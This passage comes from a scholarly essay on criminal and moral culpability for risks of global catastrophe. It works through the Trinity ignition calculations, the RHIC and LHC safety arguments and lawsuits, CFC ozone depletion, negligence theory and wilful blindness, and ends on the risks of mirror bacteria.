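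### Who knew, and who decided

Bethe and Konopinski were neither reckless nor negligent about the risk of igniting the atmosphere. They calculated whether it could happen, using assumptions chosen to make it seem more likely, and honestly concluded that it would not. Bethe later said that he hadn't believed in the danger "from the first minute", and at the test he worried only that the bomb would fizzle. That disbelief was not ideal in someone checking for the danger, but the calculation doesn't depend on it.

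Others were less certain. Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the air would catch fire. James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, briefly thought the air had caught fire because the flash lasted longer than he expected.

The checking had two weaknesses. Everyone who did it worked on the bomb (although Teller, one of the bomb's keenest advocates, had raised the alarm), and nobody measured the reaction before the test. Measuring it might have taken years. The fear that Germany would build a bomb first had been a reason not to wait, but Germany surrendered two months before Trinity.

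The physicists consulted almost nobody else about the risk of igniting the atmosphere. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, reports no evidence that they ever raised it with civilian authorities. Hitler, however, heard of a similar worry. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not give a final answer on whether a chain reaction might continue without end, and that Hitler was plainly not pleased.

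Secrecy explains the silence. In Bethe's case the silence hardly matters, because someone with good reason to think an act carries no risk doesn't need anyone's permission to do it. But if Compton believed there was a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, as Buck says he did, he doesn't have that excuse and should at least have told the president.

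## Particle colliders and how small a chance of extinction must be

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Some newspapers asked whether it might destroy the Earth. Physicists responded by calculating upper limits on the probability that it would, which nobody had done for the Trinity test. People could then argue about whether those limits were low enough.

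The main fear was that a collision would create a strangelet, a tiny lump of "strange matter". Ordinary nuclei contain two types of quark, and strange matter, if it exists, contains a third. A negatively charged strangelet would pull in the positively charged nuclei around it and convert them into strange matter, growing until it had consumed the planet.

In the paper that questioned Compton's figure, Kent lists what would have to be true for this to happen. Strange matter would have to be stable, and negatively charged lumps of it would have to hold together. Collisions between gold nuclei would have to be able to make such a lump, which would then have to survive the impacts that slowed it down and start a runaway reaction with the nuclei it met. Physicists generally think that theory rules out making such a lump. If they were wrong, the other conditions would be plausible.

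### Limits from the Moon and the stars

Because theory can be wrong, two groups of physicists also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, include heavy nuclei that have been striking the Moon for about 4.5 billion years. If such collisions readily made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would no longer exist. Busza and colleagues, who reviewed the danger for Brookhaven, used the Moon's survival to calculate an upper limit on the chance of a catastrophe during RHIC's planned ten years. In the final version of their paper, this limit ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on assumptions about how strangelets form.

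Dar and colleagues, from the European laboratory CERN, saw a gap in this argument. A strangelet made on the Moon might be moving so fast that it would break up before doing any harm, while one made in a collider could be almost at rest. They looked instead at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Dangerous strangelets from those collisions would eventually end up inside new stars and make them explode. From the number of exploding stars observed, they calculated a limit on the risk of 2 in 100 million.

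These limits depend on theory too. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, looked for ways they could fail. The Moon's survival doesn't show that the collider is safe if only collisions between nuclei as heavy as gold make strangelets, because the Moon's surface is rich in iron rather than gold. The survival of stars doesn't show this either if a strangelet lasts for, say, a year, which is long enough to start destroying the Earth but too short to reach a new star. Kent thought the groups' assumptions were reasonable, but anyone who relies on a limit of 2 in 100 million needs the chance that those assumptions are wrong to be about that small.

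Both groups nevertheless first presented their limits as reassuring on their own. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their limit works out at 2 in a billion per year, which allows up to a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth over that period. Busza and colleagues, in the first version of their paper, described even a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

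Kent doubts that anyone would knowingly try to reassure the public with such a number, and he offers a guess about how the mistake arose. If a catastrophe at RHIC were almost certain, cosmic rays would have made some 10,000 deadly strangelets on the Moon, and it could hardly have survived. If the chance of catastrophe were only 1 in 10,000, they would have made about one, and the Moon would have had a 37 percent chance of escaping. Its survival rules out a near-certain catastrophe but is weak evidence against an unlikely one. If this guess is right, Busza and colleagues misread their own result, which is closer to negligence than to recklessness, because they never knowingly accepted a 1-in-10,000 chance of ending the world. They also believed that theory excluded the danger altogether.

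### From small probabilities to expected deaths

Kent multiplied the limits by the world's population, which was then about six billion. The limit from exploding stars allowed up to 120 expected deaths, and the weakest limit from the Moon allowed up to 60,000.

He then asked whether anyone would have authorized RHIC if a radiation hazard had made it certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public. He thinks clearly no one would have. Risk analysts usually assume that a disaster is at least as bad as the same number of separate deaths, and that a gamble with lives is at least as bad as losing the average number of lives for certain. Together these assumptions make a 2-in-100-million chance of killing six billion people at least as bad as killing 120 for certain.

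Alvaro de Rujula, who led the CERN group, called the multiplication "absurd". But if six billion people each separately ran a risk of 2 in 100 million, about 120 of them would die, and sharing the risk changes only whether the deaths come one at a time or all at once. The multiplication seems odd at first because 2 in 100 million is roughly an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year, which few people worry about.

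The figures of 120 and 60,000 are upper limits, and the true number may well be zero. Kent argues that an upper limit is reassuring by itself only if we would go ahead knowing that the danger was that high. He leaves open whether the theoretical arguments were good enough without such a limit. After he complained, Busza and colleagues withdrew their reassurances and said they would not try to decide what limit was acceptable. But Kent understands that the US government had relied partly on the original version of their paper when it authorized the experiments, and Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003.

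### A standard borrowed from nuclear waste

To find out how low the limit should have been, Kent turned to the rules of Britain's National Radiological Protection Board for nuclear waste sites. The Board required operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to health until it was below one in a million per year. His derivation goes like this:

1. The accidents in question would typically kill fewer than ten people. If we take five as typical, the rule forbids a risk above 10⁻⁶ per year of killing five people, which is 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths per year.
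2. Extinction would kill 6 × 10⁹ people, and is at least that many times as bad as one death.
3. To keep expected deaths at the same level, the chance of extinction per year must be no more than (5 × 10⁻⁶) / (6 × 10⁹), or about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶. He rounds this to 10⁻¹⁵, one in a million billion.

The limit from exploding stars was two million times higher than this, and the weakest limit from the Moon was a billion times higher.

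The Board's rule limits the risk to each person in the most exposed group. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction also exposes each person to a risk of only one in a million, so one could object that the rule would tolerate an extinction risk a billion times larger than the one Kent derived from it. But the Board could leave the number of victims out of its rule because the exposed groups were small, usually from a few people to a few hundred. The rule isn't evidence that regulators would accept the same risk for six billion people.

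Counting future people lowers the limit much further. Kent supposes that humanity might last for the billion years before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, with ten billion people alive at any time, each living for a century. That makes 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times a present population of ten billion, so the acceptable risk falls from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²² per year. He points out that the Board already requires equal protection for future people. But that rule covers people who will exist and might drink contaminated water, while extinction would prevent people from existing. He concedes that it is hard to say who would be harmed by their absence.

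### The Learned Hand rule

None of this takes account of what the experiment might achieve. American judges have a simple formula for weighing a danger against the cost of avoiding it, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947 in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore. A person is negligent for omitting a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Hand was deciding who should pay for a sunken barge, so the formula belongs to civil law. It is still a useful way to test whether a risk is unjustifiable in the criminal law's sense.

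The surest precaution against a dangerous collider is not to run it, and the burden is then whatever benefit the collider would have brought. Running it is justified only if *P* is no greater than *B*/*L*. If we measure the benefit in lives, we can calculate the highest probability of extinction that it would justify:

| Benefit of taking the risk | Highest justified chance, counting 8 billion people | Highest justified chance, counting 10¹⁷ lives |
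| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 lives | 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 1 life | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 1,000 lives | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1 million lives | 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹¹ |

The top row is equivalent to a one-in-five chance of killing one person, the risk each time Malone pulled the trigger. A chance of one in 40 billion of killing everyone alive today gives the same number of expected deaths. A benefit worth 1,000 lives would justify a chance of at most one in eight million.

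The figures in the middle column are not especially cautious. In the last row, a benefit worth a million lives justifies a 1-in-8,000 chance of killing everyone, which many people would think far too high. Those people may be giving weight to future people, or they may think extinction is worse than any number of separate deaths. The right-hand column does count future people, but only as victims. If a discovery would also benefit everyone who lives later, the benefit grows along with the loss, and the limit rises again.

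The benefits of particle physics are hard to quantify. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, reports that its supporters generally concede that as an investment it brings "no return". The American judge Richard Posner noticed that the difficulty of quantifying the benefits helps supporters, because it stumps anyone who wants to argue that the costs are greater. Under Hand's formula, that difficulty should count against them, since a benefit that nobody can value doesn't outweigh the loss of eight billion lives just because it inspires awe.

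Physicists also had precautions available that would have been far less burdensome than giving up the experiment. Kent thinks that more theoretical work, perhaps with a cautious series of smaller experiments, could almost certainly have greatly lowered the RHIC limits. Hand's formula applies to that precaution too, with a delay of some years as the burden.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

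Suppose a report puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument's being sound, with ¬*A* meaning that it is flawed. The probability we want is then

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X*|*A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X*|¬*A*) *P*(¬*A*).

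In their example, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. This raises the probability of catastrophe from the report's figure of one in a billion to (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³), or just over one in a million. With eight billion people at risk, expected deaths rise from 8 to about 8,000. Almost all of this risk comes from the chance that the argument is flawed, so the total would hardly change if the report's figure were a billion times smaller.

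A flaw rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic. One analysis of biomedical journals suggested that, with closer scrutiny, editors would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers. Physicists may be more careful, but Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument from exploding stars. If each step has a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument has a 0.3 percent chance of containing one. The error may be in the arithmetic, the theory or how scientists applied it, as when the designers of Castle Bravo ignored lithium-7.

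The RHIC argument turned out to have a flaw. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people would find themselves on a surviving planet even if most planets had been destroyed. After correcting for this, they still found a risk below 10⁻¹² per year.

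Johnson traces a similar history in CERN's assurances about its Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions. CERN answered in a 2003 report that any such black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, an effect that no experiment had confirmed. After a pioneer of the theory cast doubt on it in 2004, CERN commissioned new work, which led to a 2008 paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano.

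If the LHC is allowed to cause at most 1,000 expected deaths, and its safety argument has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent. Ord and colleagues thought it overly bold to assume this without a further argument. Their own examples make the assumption seem less bold. In one, Tegmark and Bostrom found a mistake in the case for RHIC's safety but no reason to think RHIC dangerous, and physicists had other grounds for believing it was safe.

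The best remedy is to have several arguments that would not all fail together. Giddings and Mangano first argued that black holes should decay. Any that didn't decay should keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made dangerous ones that stayed in the Earth. Even if the black holes were stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues consider this combination much stronger than any one argument alone.

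Relying on a safety calculation isn't reckless merely because you know, as everyone does, that you can make mistakes. The colleague who wrongly thought the microbiologist's filter was sound wasn't reckless for that reason either. The possibility of error matters more to negligence. When a mistake could kill everyone, a competent person would have someone independent check the argument and would be suspicious of a surprisingly small estimate of the risk.

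### A sliding threshold or a fixed floor

Under Hand's formula, the larger the possible loss, the smaller the probability needed to make a risk unacceptable, with no lower limit. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) takes its title from this principle. The alternative is to set a fixed probability below which people may disregard a risk, however large the possible loss.

Kent describes the "asteroid test", a proposed threshold for acceptable risk that people at Brookhaven and CERN discussed. An asteroid ten kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might well wipe out humanity. The test accepts any artificial extinction risk smaller than this natural one, which can be put at around 10⁻⁹ per year. Kent objects that, although everyone alive will probably die within 120 years anyway, an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by saying that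 natural deaths far outnumber the ones it causes. Scientists are also looking for ways to reduce the asteroid risk rather than simply accepting it.

A floor also lets people divide a large risk into small ones. A thousand experiments that each carry a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction together carry a one-in-a-million chance, although each passes the test. Still, a floor would give people a rule they can consult before they act, which is what Robinson wants from the law. The sliding threshold is harder to use. To show that an extinction risk is below 10⁻¹⁵, a laboratory would need about five independent arguments, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. Some critics call Kent's standard Utopian for reasons like this. He replies that nobody has yet shown that it is impossible to apply consistently, and that he would reconsider it if someone did.

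### Pencils, dragons and muggers

If no probability is too small to matter, then almost anything might be reckless, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. A collider is different because physicists can describe how running it might destroy the Earth, but have no comparable account of how leaving it off might do so.

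Defenders of the LHC jokingly made a similar objection. The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed told *The New York Times* that there was a minuscule probability the collider "might make dragons that might eat us up", because quantum mechanics gives almost anything some tiny chance of happening. Johnson calls this a straw man. Critics were worried about a particular process that current theory allowed, and never argued that the LHC was dangerous because anything is possible. A tobacco company could equally dismiss warnings about its cigarettes by saying they have some quantum chance of turning into dynamite.

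A harder objection is called Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens some enormous disaster unless you hand over your wallet. However little you believe him, he can always make the disaster so large that multiplying its size by its probability favours paying. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, which is about AI, sets the objection aside because the probabilities people claim for AI risk are far from tiny, but this reply doesn't work for colliders, where the probabilities are tiny.

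The philosopher Henry Shue, writing about climate change, proposed conditions under which people should act against a danger without waiting for a precise probability. The possible loss must be massive. People must understand the mechanism that would cause it, and the conditions for that mechanism must be accumulating. The cost of prevention must not be excessive, given the size of the loss and the other things people need to pay for. The mugger's threat and the pencil example both fail to meet these conditions because neither includes a mechanism that people understand.

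A strangelet catastrophe would be a massive loss, and postponing an experiment is affordable. But physicists understood the mechanism only as a chain of hypotheses, most of which they had reason to reject, and nothing suggested that the conditions for it were building up. Shue's test therefore wouldn't have required Brookhaven to stop. Brookhaven may still have had a duty to act on other grounds, because Shue offers his conditions only as sufficient for such a duty. His condition that the mechanism be understood is also hardest to meet in research at the edge of knowledge, where an experiment might be dangerous because nobody understands what it will do.

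Lawyers object differently, pointing out that the Code requires a risk to be substantial as well as unjustifiable. A one-in-eight-million chance isn't substantial in ordinary speech, so on this view imposing it can't be reckless, however bad the consequences. The reply is that the unjustifiability requirement is enough to separate reckless risks from acceptable ones. It rules out risking the planet for fun but allows dropping a pencil, without a separate test of the risk's size. English law already has no requirement that the risk be substantial.

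A court would be reluctant to accept that reply, because it makes the word "substantial" in the Code redundant. A better reading keeps the requirement and applies it to the probability and the harm together, following Robinson's sliding scale. A one-in-eight-million chance of killing eight billion people, which amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, is then substantial. A defendant could fairly complain that no court had told her so in advance. Even if she lost that argument, the prosecution would still have to meet the Code's other tests.

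### The collider lawsuits

After the dispute over RHIC, CERN's physicists largely stopped giving probabilities. According to Johnson, CERN's chief science officer told a reporter in 2007 that officials had instructions to call the probability zero rather than very small. When the astronomer Martin Rees put the risk from the LHC at no more than one in 50 million, the CERN theorist John Ellis got him to say that he had never made an estimate and did not believe there was any risk. Giddings and Mangano had found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". CERN's safety group, relying on their paper, wrote of "no conceivable danger", and the committee that reviewed the group's report called it "proof". CERN tells the public in *Safety of the LHC* that the collisions present no danger.

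People who sincerely believe that a risk is zero cannot be reckless about it. But when an institution tells its staff to say "zero", outsiders can't easily know whether the staff believe it. All five members of the safety group worked in CERN's theory division, and Ellis later called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion".

In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to stop the LHC, arguing that US agencies had helped to build it without the environmental review that American law requires for a "major Federal action". Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2008), without deciding whether the machine was safe. She ruled that the US role was too small to count as a major federal action, because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the construction cost ($531 million)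 and had no vote at CERN. She remarked that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but thought it should be settled through politics rather than in her court.

Wagner appealed, and the Ninth Circuit ruled against him in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). The judges held that a "speculative fear of future harm" does not give a person the right to sue. They added that an order against the US government would achieve nothing, because CERN controlled the collider and Wagner had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit.

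If an American court had reached the question of safety, it would have had little to guide it. When someone asks a judge to halt an activity before trial, the judge normally weighs the harm to each side. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how this analysis begins to fail when the alleged harm is the end of the planet. In 1946 a federal appeals court, worried that a coal mine might undermine a railway, said it would "not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that rule would have closed both the LHC and most railways.

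Johnson proposes that judges examine the people who produced a safety assessment instead of trying to settle the physics. Judges could ask whether the assessors' careers depended on the answer and how many judgment calls the argument involved, since a long, complicated argument offers more opportunities for bias than a short one. These questions require no knowledge of physics, and the answers would also help in deciding whether someone who relied on the assessment was negligent.

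Germany's Federal Constitutional Court came closest to saying how small the risk must be. A German woman living in Zurich, who feared that the Earth might have less than five years left, wanted her government to use its influence at CERN to limit the LHC's energy. In Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), the judges endorsed the principle that the greater the danger to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act. For harm on an apocalyptic scale, scientific knowledge must "practically exclude" the possibility. If experts cannot fully exclude a comprehensible route to such a disaster, the state must take precautions and hold back from any dangerous activity in which it is involved.

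The judges set a minimum for this threshold, though not a numerical one. They held that everyone in a scientific society has to bear the uncertainty that remains beyond reasonable doubt, since large experiments would otherwise be impossible. To show that a danger exceeds this minimum, a person must give a coherent account of it, even if the danger is the destruction of the Earth. The woman lost because she could not coherently explain how the disaster she feared would happen, according to the ruling quoted in *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010). Some of the ideas she relied on had never appeared in a scientific publication.

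This serves much the same purpose as Shue's demand for a mechanism, and it would rule out the pencil, the dragons and the mugger. Its weakness is that the judges left the scientific assessment to the government, which was entitled to rely on the prevailing scientific opinion. Johnson points out that in particle physics, almost everyone qualified to judge either works with CERN or knows people who do.

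## Ozone-destroying chemicals, mirror bacteria and the duty to look ahead

From the 1930s to the 1990s, manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) into refrigerators, and later into spray cans. These gases destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Nobody thought of this danger for more than forty years, whereas the physicists at Los Alamos and Brookhaven had considered the dangers of their work. CFCs are therefore a good case for asking whether people can deserve blame for harm they never foresaw.

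Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, developed CFCs with his colleagues around 1930. Refrigerators then used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. Midgley wanted a gas that was neither poisonous nor flammable, and he showed that CFCs were neither by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it.

He wasn't even negligent about the ozone layer. In 1930 the geophysicist Sydney Chapman was only just publishing the first theory of how ozone forms, and no competent chemist in Midgley's place would have suspected that chlorine from a refrigerator could destroy it. (His earlier invention, leaded petrol, is another matter, because he defended it in public after lead had already poisoned him.)

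The consequences could have been much worse, and Midgley would have been no more to blame. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the chemist Paul Crutzen considered what would have happened if the industry had made its gases with bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine does. He thought an ozone hole would have opened everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause.

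### The warning of 1974

CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything, but this also means they last for decades after they escape. In 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock reported finding one of them in the air all over the Atlantic, and wrote that these gases posed "no conceivable hazard". The year before, DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had invited its competitors to help pay for research into what became of the gases.

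Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, took up the same question in late 1973 and had an alarming answer within about three months. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom can break up one ozone molecule after another, destroying many thousands. Molina and Rowland published this in *Nature* in 1974.

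Scientists began to realize only around 1970 that traces of a gas could destroy ozone in such a cycle. So although two chemists then needed only three months to find the danger, any negligence by the manufacturers in not finding it first lasted a few years at most. The best argument that they were negligent is that they were releasing hundreds of thousands of tonnes a year of a gas they knew did not break down, and DuPont itself saw that somebody ought to ask where it went.

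After 1974 the manufacturers could no longer claim to be unaware of the risk, and argued instead that the theory was unproven. In 1975 DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. Estimates of the damage did vary widely. Committees of the US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss of ozone at about 16 percent in 1979 and at only 2 to 4 percent in 1984.

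A person can be aware of a risk without believing that the harm will happen. A manager who gave Molina and Rowland a one-in-five chance of being right knew that he might be destroying the ozone layer. Whether he was reckless then depended on what the CFCs were for. Keeping vaccines cold is a much better reason for taking the risk than propelling hairspray, which a hand pump can do. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and companies that kept selling them for that purpose elsewhere are the hardest to defend.

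In 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third. An American satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. No model had predicted such a hole, because the models left out the reactions of chlorine on the surfaces of icy cloud particles. The failure to predict the hole does little to excuse the manufacturers, because someone who knowingly risks destroying ozone is still reckless if he destroys it faster than anyone expected.

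In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century, and they later decided to end it almost completely. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, but it and other companies continued for several more years. By then they could be practically certain that more CFCs would mean less ozone and some additional skin cancers, which is closer to knowledge than to recklessness. The Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness requires the risk to be unjustifiable, but its definition of knowledge has no such test. A company that made CFCs to keep hospital refrigerators running during the phase-out would therefore count as acting knowingly, the more serious grade, and would have to rely on the choice-of-evils defence.

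### The world avoided

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which no government ever regulated ozone-destroying chemicals and their production grew by 3 percent a year. Ozone in this world fell 17 percent below its 1980 level by 2020 and 67 percent below it by 2065. The polar losses lasted all year. In the tropics, ozone in the lower stratosphere held steady until about 2053, then collapsed to near zero within five years. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in summer at northern mid-latitudes.

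At 3 percent annual growth, production increases tenfold in the 78 years between the Montreal Protocol and 2065. Governments would surely have acted at some point as the ozone disappeared, so the simulation shows what regulation prevented only if nothing else would have prevented it. It isn't a forecast, and it doesn't estimate deaths or predict extinction. It is also a poor guide to the manufacturers' fault, because it relies on chemistry that nobody understood in 1974. Blaming them for ignoring its results would be like judging Compton by the true chance that the air would ignite.

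### Whether anyone deserves blame for a risk they didn't notice

The legal philosophers Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan argue in *Negligence*, a chapter of their book *Crime and Culpability* (2009), that negligence deserves no blame. In their view, people deserve blame only for what they can control, which is their choices given what they believe at the time. Someone who doesn't have a danger in mind can't choose to guard against it, and she can't decide to notice it without already knowing what to notice. They conclude that we are not "morally culpable for taking risks of which we are unaware", as quoted in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship.

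Alexander and Ferzan agree that culpability consists in caring too little about other people. In *The Essence of Culpability*, another chapter of the book, they treat recklessness as the model for all culpability. On their account, a person shows too little concern by choosing to impose a risk she perceives for reasons too weak to justify it.

In *Against Negligence Liability*, Ferzan and Alexander (2011) also call the "reasonable person" test arbitrary. A reasonable person who knew everything would never have sold CFCs, while one who knew only what the manufacturers knew would have done as they did. A court has to imagine someone whose knowledge falls in between, and it is unclear how much atmospheric chemistry a reasonable refrigerant maker would have read by 1972. This is a serious problem in borderline cases, but some cases are clear. The microbiologist who never inspects her filter needs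 no unusual knowledge to see that she should.

R. A. Duff replies that a failure to notice can itself show indifference. The microbiologist may have failed to look at the filter because she never thought about the people in the town. In *Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference*, Simons (2014) treats such indifference as a ground for blame alongside the usual ranking of mental states, which is based mostly on what people believed. But even devoted parents forget things, sometimes with fatal results, so a lapse is weak evidence of indifference without further support, such as a history of ignoring complaints.

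Moore and Hurd, in *Punishing the Awkward, the Stupid, the Weak, and the Selfish* (2011), list other grounds that writers have offered for blaming inadvertence, including an unused capacity to notice, a defect of character that explains the failure to notice, and an earlier fault in acquiring that defect or not getting rid of it. Unused capacity seems to fit the CFC makers best, since they employed excellent chemists and could have had them study the stratosphere.

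The argument from control is weakest for organizations like these. A person can't decide what will occur to her, but a company can control what it notices by budgeting for checks in advance and making them part of somebody's job. Most of the activities that might endanger everyone take place in companies, laboratories and governments, so even someone who accepts Alexander and Ferzan's view of forgetful parents could reject it for those activities.

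### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Another reply is that blame does require a choice, but the choice may have come earlier. The microbiologist who turns on the fan without thinking may have decided that morning to skip the inspection. The philosopher Holly Smith called an earlier failure of this kind a "benighting act", because it leaves the person ignorant later.

Walen (2010), in *Crime, Culpability and Moral Luck*, uses this point to criticize Alexander and Ferzan, who hold that luck in how things turn out makes no difference to blame. Walen argues that a careless person's lack of awareness is also a matter of luck, which results from "his earlier choice not to pay as much attention" as he should have. If so, Alexander and Ferzan have no good reason to let it excuse him.

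They can answer that the earlier choice is culpable only if she knew then that skipping the inspection was risky. If she knew, she was reckless in the morning, and the law doesn't need a separate category of negligence. If she didn't, we have to look for a still earlier choice, and may never find one that she made knowing the risk.

Tracing works better if the earlier awareness can be general. Nobody cutting a research budget in 1972 could have foreseen the Antarctic ozone hole, but he could have known that filling the world's air with a new and long-lasting gas might do some serious harm. That is enough to make declining to investigate a choice to run a risk. It also suggests how much investigation to expect. Adapting Learned Hand's formula, a person should investigate if

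*c* < *s* × *L*,

where *c* is the cost of the inquiry, *s* the chance that it would reveal a danger in time to avoid it, and *L* the loss. If *L* is eight billion lives and the inquiry costs as much as one life is worth, the duty begins at a one-in-eight-billion chance of finding something. Taken literally, this would have people investigating forever, so there has to be some feature of the activity that prompts the inquiry. Obvious candidates are that its products last for a long time, spread around the world, multiply by themselves or have no natural precedent. CFCs spread and lasted, and Lovelock's measurements had made this plain by 1973.

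### Wilful blindness

Lawyers call deliberately avoiding knowledge of a fact wilful blindness, and they usually treat it as equivalent to knowledge. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man drove a car into the United States from Mexico with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He knew about the compartment but said he didn't know what was in it. The appeal court held that he could not escape conviction by deliberately avoiding the truth. Under the Model Penal Code, a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it doesn't.

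The US Supreme Court added a condition in a patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). Besides believing that the fact is highly probable, the person must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The company in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him the design was copied. A laboratory director could similarly avoid learning of a danger by commissioning a safety review and withholding the data that worried her most from the reviewers.

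The usual reason for treating wilful blindness as knowledge is that the person already knows enough to stop, and avoids the last piece of evidence only so that she can deny having had it. That reasoning requires the suspected fact to be highly probable, so it rarely fits extinction risks. A director who thinks there is a 1 percent chance that an experiment is deadly, and cancels the test that would settle the question, is not wilfully blind in the legal sense. But her suspicion is enough awareness of the risk for recklessness, and cancelling a cheap test makes taking that risk much harder to justify.

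### Whether it pays not to ask

Suppose two companies each develop a profitable new chemical. One company's director commissions a study, learns that the chemical has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and sells it anyway. The other company's director sells its chemical without commissioning a study. If only conscious risk-taking is culpable, the first director may be a criminal and the second innocent, even though only the first tried to find out the risk.

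If the danger never crossed the second director's mind, Alexander and Ferzan would excuse him. If he suspected something and decided against a study, Antill's way of measuring concern can be extended to him. Let *R* be the benefit of selling the chemical, *c* the cost of the study, *s* the chance he gives to the chemical's being deadly, and *w* the weight he gives to the catastrophe. Assume that the study would settle the question. Without it he expects a loss of *sw*. With it he pays *c* and, if the danger is real, also gives up *R*. He skips the study only if

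*sw* < *c* + *sR*, or equivalently *w* < *R* + *c*/*s*.

If the benefit is worth 1,000, the study costs 1, and the director who refused it suspected a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, he must have given the catastrophe a weight below 2,000. The first director could have given it a weight of almost 100,000 (1,000 divided by 0.01) and still have gone ahead. These are upper limits, as they were for the drivers, so the first director may have cared just as little. But proceeding after an investigation is not automatically worse than never investigating, and refusing a cheap study can be stronger evidence of indifference.

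A rule that excuses people who are unaware of a danger therefore doesn't protect those who suspect one and avoid finding out. It does protect an organization where nobody raises the question. A company's lawyers may well prefer that nobody does, because internal research can become evidence against the company that funded it, as fossil fuel companies have discovered with their own forecasts. Legislators could remove the advantage of not asking by making it an offence to skip a required investigation, whatever it would have found. Someone who knows of the requirement and ignores it has made a conscious choice, which partly answers Alexander and Ferzan's objection.

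### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life almost always uses only one. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. None exists, and natural life could not evolve into one, but a laboratory might eventually build one.

According to the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), mirror bacteria might evade immune systems as well as the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check, because all of these evolved to recognize natural bacteria. Mirror bacteria could then cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants, and spread like an invasive species. Few existing antibiotics would work. Even if doctors could develop treatments for people, protecting every other species at risk would probably be impossible.

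Some biologists had been trying to create such organisms. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave nearly $4 million to two projects that aimed "to design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025). Scientists had talked informally about the risks for decades, but WHO says nobody had assessed them thoroughly. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports that enthusiasm began to fade when synthetic biologists discussed the goal with scientists in other fields.

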